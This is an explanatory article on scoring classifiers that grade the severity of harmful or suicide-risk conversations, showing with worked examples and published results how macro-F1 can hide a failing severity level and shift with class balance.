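# Macro-F1 and uneven accuracy across severity levels in classifiers of harmful conversation

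## What does it mean to grade harm in a conversation, and how is a grader scored?

A severity classifier is a program that grades a piece of conversation on an ordered scale of harm or risk, such as none, mild, moderate and severe. Companies that run chatbots and forums use these classifiers to decide what to block, what to pass to a human reviewer and when to show a crisis line number. Some classifiers are small models trained on labelled examples, while others are general-purpose language models instructed to pick a level from written descriptions. To find out how often a classifier is right, researchers usually run it on conversations that people have already graded and compare its answers with those grades, called reference labels. They often condense the comparison into a single figure, macro-F1, which is the plain average of one score per severity level. The usefulness of that figure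 depends on what the levels mean and on the scores being averaged.

### Why a grade and not just a flag

The simplest safety classifier answers yes or no, which Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond the Flag* is not enough for suicide risk. A perfect yes/no classifier would flag both a person who writes that they wish they weren't here and a person who has pills and has chosen a night to take them. A clinician would talk with the first person, make a safety plan and schedule a follow-up. The second person needs prompt evaluation, help putting the pills out of reach and, if an attempt is under way, an ambulance. A service that has only the flag must either treat every disclosure as an emergency, which exhausts crisis services and subjects people in milder distress to unnecessary escalation, or respond to everyone at the same low intensity and risk failing the second person.

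Krishnan and colleagues also tested whether existing tools could assign the grade. They ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for harmful content, on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. It separated less serious posts from more serious ones well, but it put too many posts in the most severe level, so passive distress and active planning tended to get the same grade.

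The law may also support grading severity. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". They must also refer anyone who expresses such thoughts to crisis services, and from July 2027 they must report to the state every year. Krishnan and colleagues take the measurement requirement as a reason to grade severity, but the wording they quote doesn't mention levels, so a company might well argue that a good detector is enough.

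AI companies already act on something like a grade. Anthropic's internal procedures for handling reports that a user may be in danger include assessing how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its systems have sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the severity. Those systems either block content or don't, but the decision depends on a severity estimate and a threshold.

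### Four scales side by side

Harm severity has no common scale. Krishnan and colleagues derive theirs from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical tool for sorting patients by risk. Microsoft publishes definitions of the severity levels in Azure AI Content Safety, its moderation product for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) grades question-and-answer pairs for research on training safer models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies a four-level scale to 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find cases where it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

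| Scale | Levels, lowest first | What separates the levels | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt | How close the writer seems to be to acting | One forum post |
| Microsoft | 0 to 7, or trimmed to 0, 2, 4, 6 | The consequences of showing the content | One text or image |
| Ji and colleagues | Minor, moderate, severe (unsafe pairs only) | How far the harm reaches and what recovery takes | One question with its answer |
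| Sharma and colleagues | None, mild, moderate, severe | How strongly the chatbot could distort beliefs, values or actions | One conversation |

The suicide-risk scale has the most concrete definitions. An Indicator post mentions suicide without a clear sign that the writer is at risk, as when the writer is worried about a friend. Ideation covers hopelessness and passive thoughts of death with no plan. Behavior begins when the writer considers methods, looks into means or mentions having them. Attempt covers a past or imminent attempt, a note or a goodbye. Each level also has a clinical response, and Krishnan and colleagues describe the label as a proxy for how intense a response the post warrants.

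Ji and colleagues define severity differently. Minor harm passes without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, may hurt individuals badly, and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time, and requires national or international resources. Under these definitions, a single person's suicide would seem to count as moderate, but it is at the very top of the Columbia-derived scale. Scores for "severe" on the two scales therefore can't be compared as if they measured the same skill.

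The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience too. Microsoft's trimmed scale merges neighbouring pairs, so 0 and 1 become 0, 2 and 3 become 2, and so on. Confusing 4 with 5 is therefore a mistake only on the full scale, while confusing 3 with 4 is a mistake on both. Some scales barely define their levels. Google Cloud's *Class HarmSeverity (0.13.12)*, a reference page for programmers, lists negligible, low, medium and high, and the description of each level only repeats its name.

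All four scales in the table have at least one middle level, with a level on either side. A classifier can mistake a middle level for a higher or a lower one. On the suicide-risk scale, where the middle levels are Ideation and Behavior, these two mistakes lead to quite different clinical responses.

A severity level is also different from a type of harm. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) sorts 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, posted on Reddit by users, into nine categories such as manipulation, verbal aggression and no harm. These categories have no order, so a classifier that mistakes manipulation for verbal aggression can't be described as off by one level.

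### The content, its author or the chatbot

Two people can read the same conversation, assign different levels and both be right, because they are grading different things.

Microsoft grades content, and the levels of its self-harm scale reflect the consequences of showing a text to someone. The sample text for level 3 comes from a person who has lost a friend, has thoughts of self-harm and is asking for advice. The sample for level 4 is a joke about people killing themselves, and level 6 includes instructions for suicide. This order is defensible for a company deciding which texts to block, but it would be close to useless for deciding whom to help. The joker may be in no danger, yet ranks above the grieving person, whose level 3 would become a 2 on the trimmed scale.

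Krishnan and colleagues grade the risk to the person who wrote the text. Annotators of an earlier corpus of 452 Korean posts instead graded how harmful the content was, from non-suicide up to illegal. Krishnan and colleagues note that both tasks are called suicide content detection, so a reader comparing published scores has to check which task each paper means.

The third possibility is to grade the chatbot's conduct. *PKU-SafeRLHF* roughly fits here because it grades a question together with the model's answer, so a question about poisons followed by a refusal can count as safe. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades medical chatbots' replies from 0 to 5 based on what could happen if a patient acted on them, so even an accurate reply can score high.

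In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) grade only the chatbot's responses. They mark each of eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or promising to agree with the user whatever happens, as present or absent. They leave the user out because psychological harm depends on circumstances that the transcript doesn't contain and may build up over many sessions. The transcript does contain the chatbot's responses, and its developer can change how it responds. The marks don't measure severity, and the researchers state that a single detection is not evidence of harm.

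A grader can assess both the user and the chatbot if it grades them separately. Sharma and colleagues rate the potential for distortion on one scale and the user's vulnerability on another, so a user in acute crisis counts as severely vulnerable even if every reply was faultless. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a similar two-step procedure. Annotators first decide whether a turn contains a risk of self-harm or of harm to others, then judge whether the chatbot's escalation was proportionate to that risk.

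### The unit, and why serious levels are rare

Krishnan and colleagues labelled single posts because a moderation endpoint scores one message at a time. Older suicide-risk corpora, including the one behind the 2019 CLPsych shared task (a competition in which research teams worked on the same data), gave each user one label based on their posting history. A user with one alarming post and fifty ordinary ones would get one label in those corpora and fifty-one under Krishnan and colleagues' method.

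*MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) grades synthetic dialogues of ten rounds. Psychology experts labelled social-media posts under a protocol inspired by the Columbia scale, and OpenAI's GPT-4o expanded the posts into exchanges between a user and a supporter.

Graders use longer units because a single message often doesn't show the risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but alarming after earlier signs of distress, which may have appeared in a separate conversation. To catch these, OpenAI has a model write short notes on safety-relevant context and keeps them for a limited time. Grading a whole from its parts also requires a rule for combining their grades. The medical study scores six categories of risky language in each reply and takes the highest score. It doesn't add the scores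 because sums on an ordered scale have no clear meaning and could count two mild risks as a serious one.

The choice of unit changes how common the serious levels appear to be. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million, so if the share has held, about 1.35 million people a week have such conversations. Counted by message, the figure is 0.05%, even though that count also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, presumably because even people in danger send mostly ordinary messages. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement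 can change the numbers a lot because the events are so rare.

The rate of serious cases depends on which harm is graded and on the subject of the conversation. In a week of Claude traffic from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations and severe user vulnerability in about one in 300, roughly four times as many. Software development accounted for around 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations reached the moderate or severe level for any kind of distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Serious cases are rare overall largely because most conversations are about subjects where they seldom occur.

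At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain, on average, one message of the kind being tested for. Researchers therefore build enriched test sets, in which they deliberately make the rare levels more common than they are in real use. This means that researchers usually choose the mix of levels in a test set. Krishnan and colleagues drew only on a crisis forum and favoured posts that seemed to fall in levels with few examples, and 41% of their posts ended up in the top level. They caution against using that distribution to predict how many alerts a deployed system would raise. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 4.5% of dialogues are severe.

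### Scoring a grader on 2,000 conversations

Suppose a service tests a three-level classifier on 2,000 conversations, of which human annotators have graded 1,800 low, 160 medium and 40 high. These numbers are invented, and the upper levels make up a larger share than in the traffic described above. In the confusion matrix below, each row holds the conversations that truly belong to a level, according to the reference labels, and each column holds those the classifier assigned to that level.

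| True level | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,575 | 225 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Medium | 20 | 120 | 20 | 160 |
| High | 0 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total predicted | 1,595 | 350 | 55 | 2,000 |

The correct grades lie on the diagonal. The row total is the level's support, the number of test cases that truly belong to it.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier graded correctly:

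(1,575 + 120 + 35) / 2,000 = 0.865

A program that labeled every conversation "low" would have an accuracy of 0.900, because nine in ten conversations are low and accuracy counts each one equally. If the classifier had missed all 40 high conversations instead of five, its accuracy would have fallen only to 0.8475.

So each level needs its own scores, such as recall and precision. Recall is the share of a level's true cases that the classifier assigned to it, or the diagonal cell divided by its row total. For medium, that is 120 / 160 = 0.750. The false negative rate is one minus recall, here 0.250. Precision is the share of the cases assigned to a level that belong there, or the diagonal cell divided by its column total. For medium, that is 120 / 350 = 0.343, so roughly two of every three conversations in the medium queue belong at another level.

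Raising recall tends to lower precision. OpenAI says its own detection systems must tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same problem appears at the medium level. The classifier labels only one in eight of the 1,800 low conversations as medium, but that is 225 conversations, more than the 160 that are actually medium.

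F1 combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller of the two values than an ordinary average does. For medium, the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.546, but F1 is 0.471. An easier way to check F1 is to double the diagonal cell and divide by the sum of its row and column totals, which for medium gives 240 / (160 + 350) = 0.471. F1 for the other severity levels is calculated the same way.

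| Level | Support | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,800 | 0.987 | 0.875 | 0.928 |
| Medium | 160 | 0.343 | 0.750 | 0.471 |
| High | 40 | 0.636 | 0.875 | 0.737 |

The low and high classes have the same recall, but their F1 scores differ by almost 0.2 because 20 of the 55 conversations that the classifier called high were medium. F1 also weights precision and recall equally. A crisis team might reasonably give recall more weight, since a needless review takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a missed emergency can lead to a death.

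F1 also doesn't reflect which wrong grade a conversation received. Of the 40 medium conversations that the classifier missed, it graded 20 as low, so the people in them get less attention than they need, and 20 as high, which brings more attention than needed. If it had graded all 40 as low and the rest of the matrix had stayed the same, the F1 for medium would still have been 0.471.

Real results can vary this much between severity levels. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on their three severity levels and report an accuracy of 0.85. Its F1 was 0.81 for moderate harm, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the unsafe pairs in their dataset, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. Recall for minor harm was 0.47, so a reader couldn't tell from the accuracy alone that the classifier missed more than half of the minor cases.

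## How can a respectable macro-F1 hide a failing severity level?

With K severity levels, the formula for macro-F1 is:

macro-F1 = (F1 of level 1 + F1 of level 2 + … + F1 of level K) / K

Call the classifier that graded the 2,000 conversations above Classifier A. Its macro-F1 is

(0.928 + 0.471 + 0.737) / 3 = 0.712

A reader who sees only the macro-F1 of 0.712 can't tell that the classifier scores 0.471 on medium severity, and might reasonably assume it does fairly well at every level.

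### Why researchers use it anyway

Accuracy barely moves when a classifier fails on a rare level, as the example showed. Weighted F1 has the same weakness because it multiplies each level's F1 by that level's share of the test cases before adding up the scores. In the example, the low level gets 90% of the weight and the high level gets 2%, whereas macro-F1 gives each level a third.

The table compares Classifier A with two worse graders on the same 2,000 conversations.

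| Grader | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.865 | 0.887 | 0.712 |
| Classifier A, if it graded as medium the 35 high conversations it found | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.456 |
| A program that grades everything low | 0.900 | 0.853 | 0.316 |

Misclassifying every high-severity conversation lowers weighted F1 by less than 0.02 but lowers macro-F1 by 0.256. The program that grades everything low has a weighted F1 only 0.034 below Classifier A's, but its macro-F1 is less than half of Classifier A's. Macro-F1 falls sharply when a classifier misses every conversation in a small level, which is a good reason to prefer it to the other two metrics.

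In the 2019 CLPsych shared task, teams had to sort Reddit users into four levels of suicide risk from their posts, with crowdworkers' labels as the reference. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019), in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, give much the same reason for making macro-F1 the official measure, which was to help keep a single class from dominating the result. Their test set had 52 users at severe risk, 32 at no risk, 28 at moderate risk and only 13 at low risk. A team that never predicted low risk could have reached an accuracy of about 0.90, but its macro-F1 couldn't have exceeded 0.75.

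Most researchers justify their choice of metric less carefully. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, and found that macro-F1 was the most common measure. Nearly three quarters of the papers gave no argument for their measure or appealed only to custom. Others gave only a brief reason, such as label imbalance. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, which it closely resembles, and an extra mistake can sometimes raise the weighted F1 score.

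Software documentation may still lead developers to choose weighted F1. The manual page for *f1_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, describes the weighted option as altering the macro average "to account for label imbalance". A developer whose severe level is rare could easily take that as a recommendation, but the weighting makes the score depend mostly on the most common level.

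### How low one level can go

Since macro-F1 is an average, strong levels can make up for a weak one, and simple arithmetic gives the limit. If macro-F1 is m, the F1 scores of the K levels add up to K × m. No level can score above 1, so the other K − 1 levels can contribute at most K − 1. The worst level must therefore score at least

K × m − (K − 1)

or zero if that is negative. With three levels and a macro-F1 of 0.70, the floor is 2.10 − 2 = 0.10. More levels make the guarantee weaker:

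| Number of levels | Floor at macro-F1 0.70 | Floor at 0.80 | Floor at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

On a five-level scale, a macro-F1 of 0.80 doesn't rule out an F1 near zero on one level. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), a tutorial, says that a high macro-F1 indicates good performance on all classes. This is true only if "high" means well above the scores that most people would call respectable.

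When a classifier misses conversations at one severity level, it assigns them to other levels, where they count as false positives and pull F1 below 1. If the failing level is rare, these errors lower the other levels' F1 only slightly, so macro-F1 is worst at revealing failures at rare levels.

Take a Classifier B that grades all 1,800 low and all 160 medium conversations correctly. It recognises only 3 of the 40 high ones and grades the other 37 as low. The F1 for high is 2 × 3 / (40 + 3) = 0.140. Those 37 stray conversations cost the low level almost nothing, because they disappear among 1,800 correct ones, and its F1 is still 0.990. The macro-F1 of Classifier B is

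(0.990 + 1.000 + 0.140) / 3 = 0.710

Classifier A scored 0.712. It found 35 of the 40 high conversations and graded the other five as medium, so someone would probably still have looked at them. Classifier B sends 37 people in the most serious group to the bottom of the pile. Any service that had to choose between the two would want to know this, and the macro-F1 scores differ by 0.002. (Accuracy is worse than useless here, since B has 0.98 and A has 0.865.)

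The same average can also come from failures at different levels. Consider three classifiers with these F1 scores:

| Low | Medium | High | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The even classifier makes a moderate number of mistakes at every level. The one with an F1 of 0.20 at the middle level fails people who need to talk to a professional soon but don't need an ambulance. The one with 0.20 at the top level fails either people in an emergency or the crisis team, because an F1 that low can come from low recall or low precision, and the score alone doesn't show which. If every alarm is genuine but recall is only 0.11, the classifier misses about nine in ten emergencies. If it catches every emergency but precision is only 0.11, about nine in ten alarms are false.

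A geometric mean would expose some of this unevenness because it drops sharply when one score is low. Opitz discusses using it to average recalls. Applied to the F1 scores in the table, it leaves the even classifier at 0.70 and puts both uneven ones at 0.565. Because the two uneven classifiers get the same score, it can't distinguish a failure at a middle severity level from one at the top.

Ties like these also occur in practice. At SemEval 2017, 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral, a task unrelated to harm. In Opitz's recalculation, a system by Mathieu Cliche and one by Yin's team both have a macro-F1 of 66.0%. Cliche's system has recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes, while Yin's has 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. Cliche's system misses nearly half of one class, and Yin's misses a little over a third of the same class.

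*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, illustrates this limitation with an example of 100 cases in three classes. The classifier gets 80% right overall but only half of the smallest class, and its macro-F1 is 75.7%. An attentive reader can suspect a problem because macro-F1 is lower than accuracy, but the guide points out that locating the errors still requires results for each class.

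### Two formulas with one name

A published macro-F1 may not even be the average described so far. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found researchers using the name for two calculations. They call the plain average of the F1 scores "averaged F1". The other calculation, "F1 of averages", starts by averaging precision over all levels and recall over all levels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results:

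F1 of averages = 2 × average precision × average recall / (average precision + average recall)

Classifier A has an average precision of 0.656 and an average recall of 0.833. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* defines macro-F1 as the harmonic mean of these two averages, which gives 0.734. The scikit-learn library instead averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, which gives 0.712.

A gap of 0.022 is small, but Opitz and Burst proved that the gap between the two scores can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of classes is even. When the number of classes n is odd, the limit is 0.5 − 1/(2n²), or 0.444 for three classes. They also proved that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class.

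The gap arises because averaged F1 pairs each level's precision with the same level's recall, so both must be high for a level to score well. F1 of averages also multiplies each level's precision by the recall of every other level, so a level with very low recall can still contribute its high precision to the score. An extreme example from Opitz and Burst's appendix, translated into moderation, has 100 harmful messages and 10,100 harmless ones. The classifier flags all the harmful messages and 10,000 of the harmless ones.

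Recall is 1 and precision is 0.0099 for the harmful class, and the two values are swapped for the harmless class. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so averaged F1 is also about 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of averages is 0.505, even though the classifier raises a false alarm on 99% of harmless messages.

The choice of formula can therefore change which classifier scores higher. Classifier B misses 37 of the 40 high conversations, yet its F1 of averages is 0.815, compared with 0.734 for classifier A. All 3 conversations that B graded as high really were high, and this perfect precision more than offsets its recall of 0.075 at that level. Averaged F1 is already misleading because it scores the two classifiers almost equally, but F1 of averages is worse because it puts the dangerous one clearly ahead.

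It happens with real systems as well. In the SemEval 2017 results, Yin's team beats Baziotis's team, one of the two official winners, by 66.0% to 65.4% on averaged F1. On F1 of averages, Baziotis's team leads by 66.8% to 66.1%. (The organisers had ranked the systems by average recall, so neither formula decided the contest.)

Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Only ten of the 42 overview papers that Opitz checked gave a formula for their measure. One team in a 2023 contest reported that it had trained its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro-F1 from average precision and average recall. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, and ask researchers to at least say which version they report. From here on, macro-F1 means averaged F1.

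### Levels that are missing from the test data

When the most serious level is rare, a small test set may contain no cases of it. If the classifier also never predicts that level, the level's F1 is zero divided by zero, and the macro-F1 depends on how the software handles the undefined score.

Suppose a four-level classifier has an F1 of 0.80 on each of the three levels that occur in the test data, while the fourth, severe, neither occurs nor is predicted. By default, scikit-learn averages only over levels that appear in the reference labels or the predictions, so it returns a macro-F1 of 0.80. If the developer lists all four levels, scikit-learn counts the undefined F1 for severe as 0, prints a warning, and returns 0.60. The developer can also choose to count the undefined F1 as 1, which gives 0.85, or to leave it out, which gives 0.80 again.

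The default also lets a single mistake cause a large drop in the score. If there are no severe conversations but the classifier grades one as severe, that level now appears among the predictions and has a well-defined F1 of zero. The macro-F1 then falls from 0.80 to roughly 0.60.

Cross-validation makes such gaps more likely. Researchers divide the data into several parts, called folds, then train on all but one and test on the one left out. They repeat this until every fold has served as the test set, and usually average the results. If a level has few cases, each fold contains very few of them. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, by Forman and Scholz, gives an example from news classification in which 16 of 1,504 documents were on the topic of interest, with four in each of four folds. The classifier found two of the four relevant documents in one fold, none in another and all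 four in each of the other two, with no false alarms.

The F1 for this performance depends on what the researcher does with the fold in which the classifier found nothing. Counting that fold as zero and averaging gives 67%. Skipping it, because precision is undefined without positive predictions, gives 89%. Adding up the hits and errors from all four folds and calculating F1 once gives 77%.

Forman and Scholz then simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they had set in advance. With very rare classes, counting zeros made the score too low on average, skipping folds made it too high, and pooling the counts made it almost exactly right. A researcher with few severe conversations would do best to pool the folds into one confusion matrix and calculate each level's F1 from that. Skipping folds is especially worth avoiding because it discards the evidence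 that the classifier found nothing.

### Uneven scores in published systems

Macro-F1 scores for harm classifiers often average over types of harm or behaviour instead of severity levels, but these results still show how far one category can fall below the average.

Akpinar and colleagues, for example, built a detector for their eight chatbot behaviours and tested four versions of it on mostly synthetic data. Several language models had written the responses to test prompts, and one person had labelled the held-out set. The best version, which uses a simple classifier to pick out likely cases and a language model to confirm them, reached a macro-F1 of 0.791. The other three ranged from 0.708 to 0.771.

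All four versions had F1 scores between 0.526 and 0.576 on one behaviour, claiming to have emotions. The best version still averaged 0.791 across all eight behaviours, so its other seven scores must average about 0.82. Akpinar and colleagues disclose this weakness and add that their estimates for the rarest behaviours are uncertain. The weakness matters because claims of emotion were also among the behaviours the detectors flagged most often in real conversations, so a company monitoring its chatbot would get many of its alerts from one of the least reliable parts of the system.

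In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026) sorted Arabic prompts to chatbots into seven categories of harm. They fine-tuned MARBERT, a language model trained on standard and dialectal Arabic, and added a list of harm-related words and names that a second model extracted from each prompt. The macro-F1 was 0.886 on 2,405 development prompts labelled for the contest, but scores for individual categories ranged from 0.815 (harm to others) to 0.987 (adult content).

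Rarity doesn't explain the spread in F1. Hate speech had the fewest prompts, 135, and an F1 of 0.923, while harm to others had 433 prompts and the lowest F1. The largest single confusion was between harm to others and self-harm, with 28 prompts misclassified in one direction and 27 in the other. Both kinds of prompt mention weapons and injuries, but they differ in who the target is. A service that confuses them might offer a crisis line to someone planning an assault.

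These scores come from development data, which Fetouh and colleagues also used to select their model. On the contest's blind tests, macro-F1 was 0.735 for one subtask and 0.754 for the other. The paper breaks down only the development results by category. A model can fail completely on one of seven categories and still have a macro-F1 as high as 0.857, so the blind-test scores don't show whether the model did as well on the weaker categories as it had in development.

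The BRACE system does grade severity, but its results are harder to interpret. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained it to predict both the type of harm in a dialogue and its severity, on a five-level scale from normal to critical. They assembled 60,000 dialogues in Chinese, English and Spanish, mostly from existing safety datasets, and added Reddit threads that two annotators labelled, with a third settling disagreements. The headline macro-F1 of 0.934, for a version built on the language model RoBERTa, is for harm types, while the headline figure for severity is an accuracy of 0.818.

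Accuracy is a poor choice for this corpus, given how the levels are distributed:

| Level | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| Normal | 39.8% |
| Mild | 51.4% |
| Moderate | 3.2% |
| Severe | 0.9% |
| Critical | 4.6% |

The two lowest levels, normal and mild, make up 91.2% of the dialogues. A program that separated those two perfectly but graded everything more serious as mild would have an accuracy of 0.912. A program could therefore match BRACE's accuracy of 0.818 without recognising any moderate, severe or critical dialogues.

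Yu and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, a linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a basic classifier on its output. The probe beat BRACE on severity, with an accuracy of 0.917. If the 9,000 test dialogues have the same mix of levels as the corpus, about 780 of them belong to the upper three levels. A probe that classified every dialogue in the lower two levels correctly could reach 0.917 by getting only about 45 of those 780 right.

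Macro-F1 would be more informative here, and Yu and colleagues report it for severity in a separate experiment. They trained five variants of the system on 16,000 dialogues and tested them on another 1,000. The severity macro-F1 ranged from 0.357 for the variant without the chain of intermediate predictions to 0.463 for the best one. A classifier that recognises only two of the five levels can't score above 0.40, however well it does on those two. The best variant must therefore recognise some dialogues from at least three levels, but the weakest could be missing three levels entirely or be mediocre on all five.

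Scores for each level would show whether the classifier is failing at one of them. The paper's methods description lists "per-level F1 scores across five severity levels" as a measure, but none of its 16 tables contains them. An appendix says that most errors in the confusion matrix fall between mild and moderate or between severe and critical, but it doesn't give the counts. Mild dialogues outnumber moderate ones by 16 to 1, so errors between those two levels could affect only a small share of the mild dialogues but nearly all of the moderate ones.

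The missing scores also make the probe's win harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues argue that classifying severity is easier than classifying harm type because language models already learn to detect a text's intensity in their general training, and that training BRACE to distinguish harm types partly overwrites this ability. They may be right, but an accuracy of 0.917 could equally come from a probe that is very good at telling normal from mild and seldom recognises anything worse. In that case, the easy task was telling the bottom two levels apart.

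## Does macro-averaging cancel out the rarity of severe conversations?

Researchers often choose macro-F1 because one class in their data is rare. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, call it a key metric because it "accounts for both classes fairly under imbalance". Researchers who say this believe that weighting the classes equally makes the score independent of how common each class is.

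Macro-averaging only partly cancels out the rarity of severe conversations. It gives each severity level equal weight, but each level's F1 still depends on precision, which depends on how many conversations belong to the other levels. If a service gets ten times as many low-severity conversations and its classifier still grades one in eight of them as medium, the medium queue gets ten times as many false alarms but the same number of real medium conversations, so precision for medium falls.

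### One classifier, three mixes

Classifier A from the earlier example misclassifies one eighth of each level's conversations into each adjacent level. This pattern is plausible because conversations near a boundary are the hardest to place. Low and high each have one adjacent level, so their recall is 7/8, or 0.875. Medium has two, so its recall is 6/8, or 0.750.

These rates describe the classifier, and they can stay fixed while the mix of conversations changes. At 90% low, 8% medium and 2% high, the calculation runs as follows, with every quantity given as a share of all conversations:

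| Level | True share | Correctly graded | Total assigned to the level | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9000 | 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.7875 | 0.7875 + 0.0100 = 0.7975 | 0.987 | 0.928 |
| Medium | 0.0800 | 0.750 × 0.08 = 0.0600 | 0.1125 + 0.0600 + 0.0025 = 0.1750 | 0.343 | 0.471 |
| High | 0.0200 | 0.875 × 0.02 = 0.0175 | 0.0100 + 0.0175 = 0.0275 | 0.636 | 0.737 |

The 0.1125 in the medium row is the eighth of the low conversations that spills over. The three F1 scores average 0.712, as before.

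The same steps with two other mixes give quite different scores:

| Low / medium / high | F1 low | F1 medium | F1 high | Macro-F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 90% / 8% / 2% | 0.928 | 0.471 | 0.737 | 0.712 | 0.833 |
| 99% / 0.9% / 0.1% | 0.933 | 0.097 | 0.583 | 0.538 | 0.833 |

The classifier is identical in all three rows. In the last row, 8,000 conversations would include 72 medium ones, and the classifier would label 54 of them correctly. It would also label 990 low conversations and one high conversation as medium, so about 95% of the conversations in a reviewer's medium queue wouldn't belong there. The high level is nine times rarer than medium but still scores much better, because the classifier mislabels only medium conversations as high, and those are scarce too.

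Even in the last mix, the high level, at 0.1%, is slightly more common than the severe reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude traffic.

Average recall doesn't change with how common each severity level is, because the recall for each level uses only the conversations that truly belong to it. Opitz tested the usual measures for this property, which he calls prevalence invariance. Average recall and its close variants have it, while macro-F1, accuracy, weighted F1 and Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) do not.

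### Scores from different test sets

It follows that a macro-F1 of 0.83 from one paper and 0.54 from another may describe equally good classifiers. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's own results show how large the effect can be. They asked three small language models whether single sentences, mostly from tweets and Wikipedia comments, were harmful. They scored each model on the original data and again after discarding harmless sentences at random until the two classes were equal. For Meta's LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

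| Dataset | Harmful in original | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, balanced | Precision, original | Precision, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 10.8% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 28.4% | 76.4% |
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 33.2% | 57.6% | 62.6% | 43.3% | 60.0% |
| IHC (hate speech) | 38.1% | 58.4% | 63.6% | 47.8% | 60.6% |

Macro-F1 rose by 20 points on Jigsaw, where harmful sentences were rarest, and by about five on the other two datasets. Recall on Jigsaw was 98% before and after the classes were balanced. The original figures imply that LLaMA-3 wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences. With equal classes, that rate should give a precision of 98.4 / (98.4 + 30.1), or 76.6%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured 76.4%, so the change in class balance explains practically the whole gain on Jigsaw.

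The study's comparison for another model, Qwen-2.5, is less clean. Its recall on the hate speech data rose from 70.5% to 78.8%, and discarding harmless sentences shouldn't raise recall.

The mix can also change which classifier scores higher. Classifier B, which graded every low and medium conversation correctly but graded 37 of the 40 high ones as low, was level with Classifier A on the original 2,000 conversations. If each level makes up a third of the conversations, A scores 0.833 and B scores 0.608. If 99% are low, 0.9% medium and 0.1% high, B is ahead by 0.713 to 0.538. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows the same reversal for ordinary F1 and warns that researchers could exploit it by choosing a mix that favors their own classifier.

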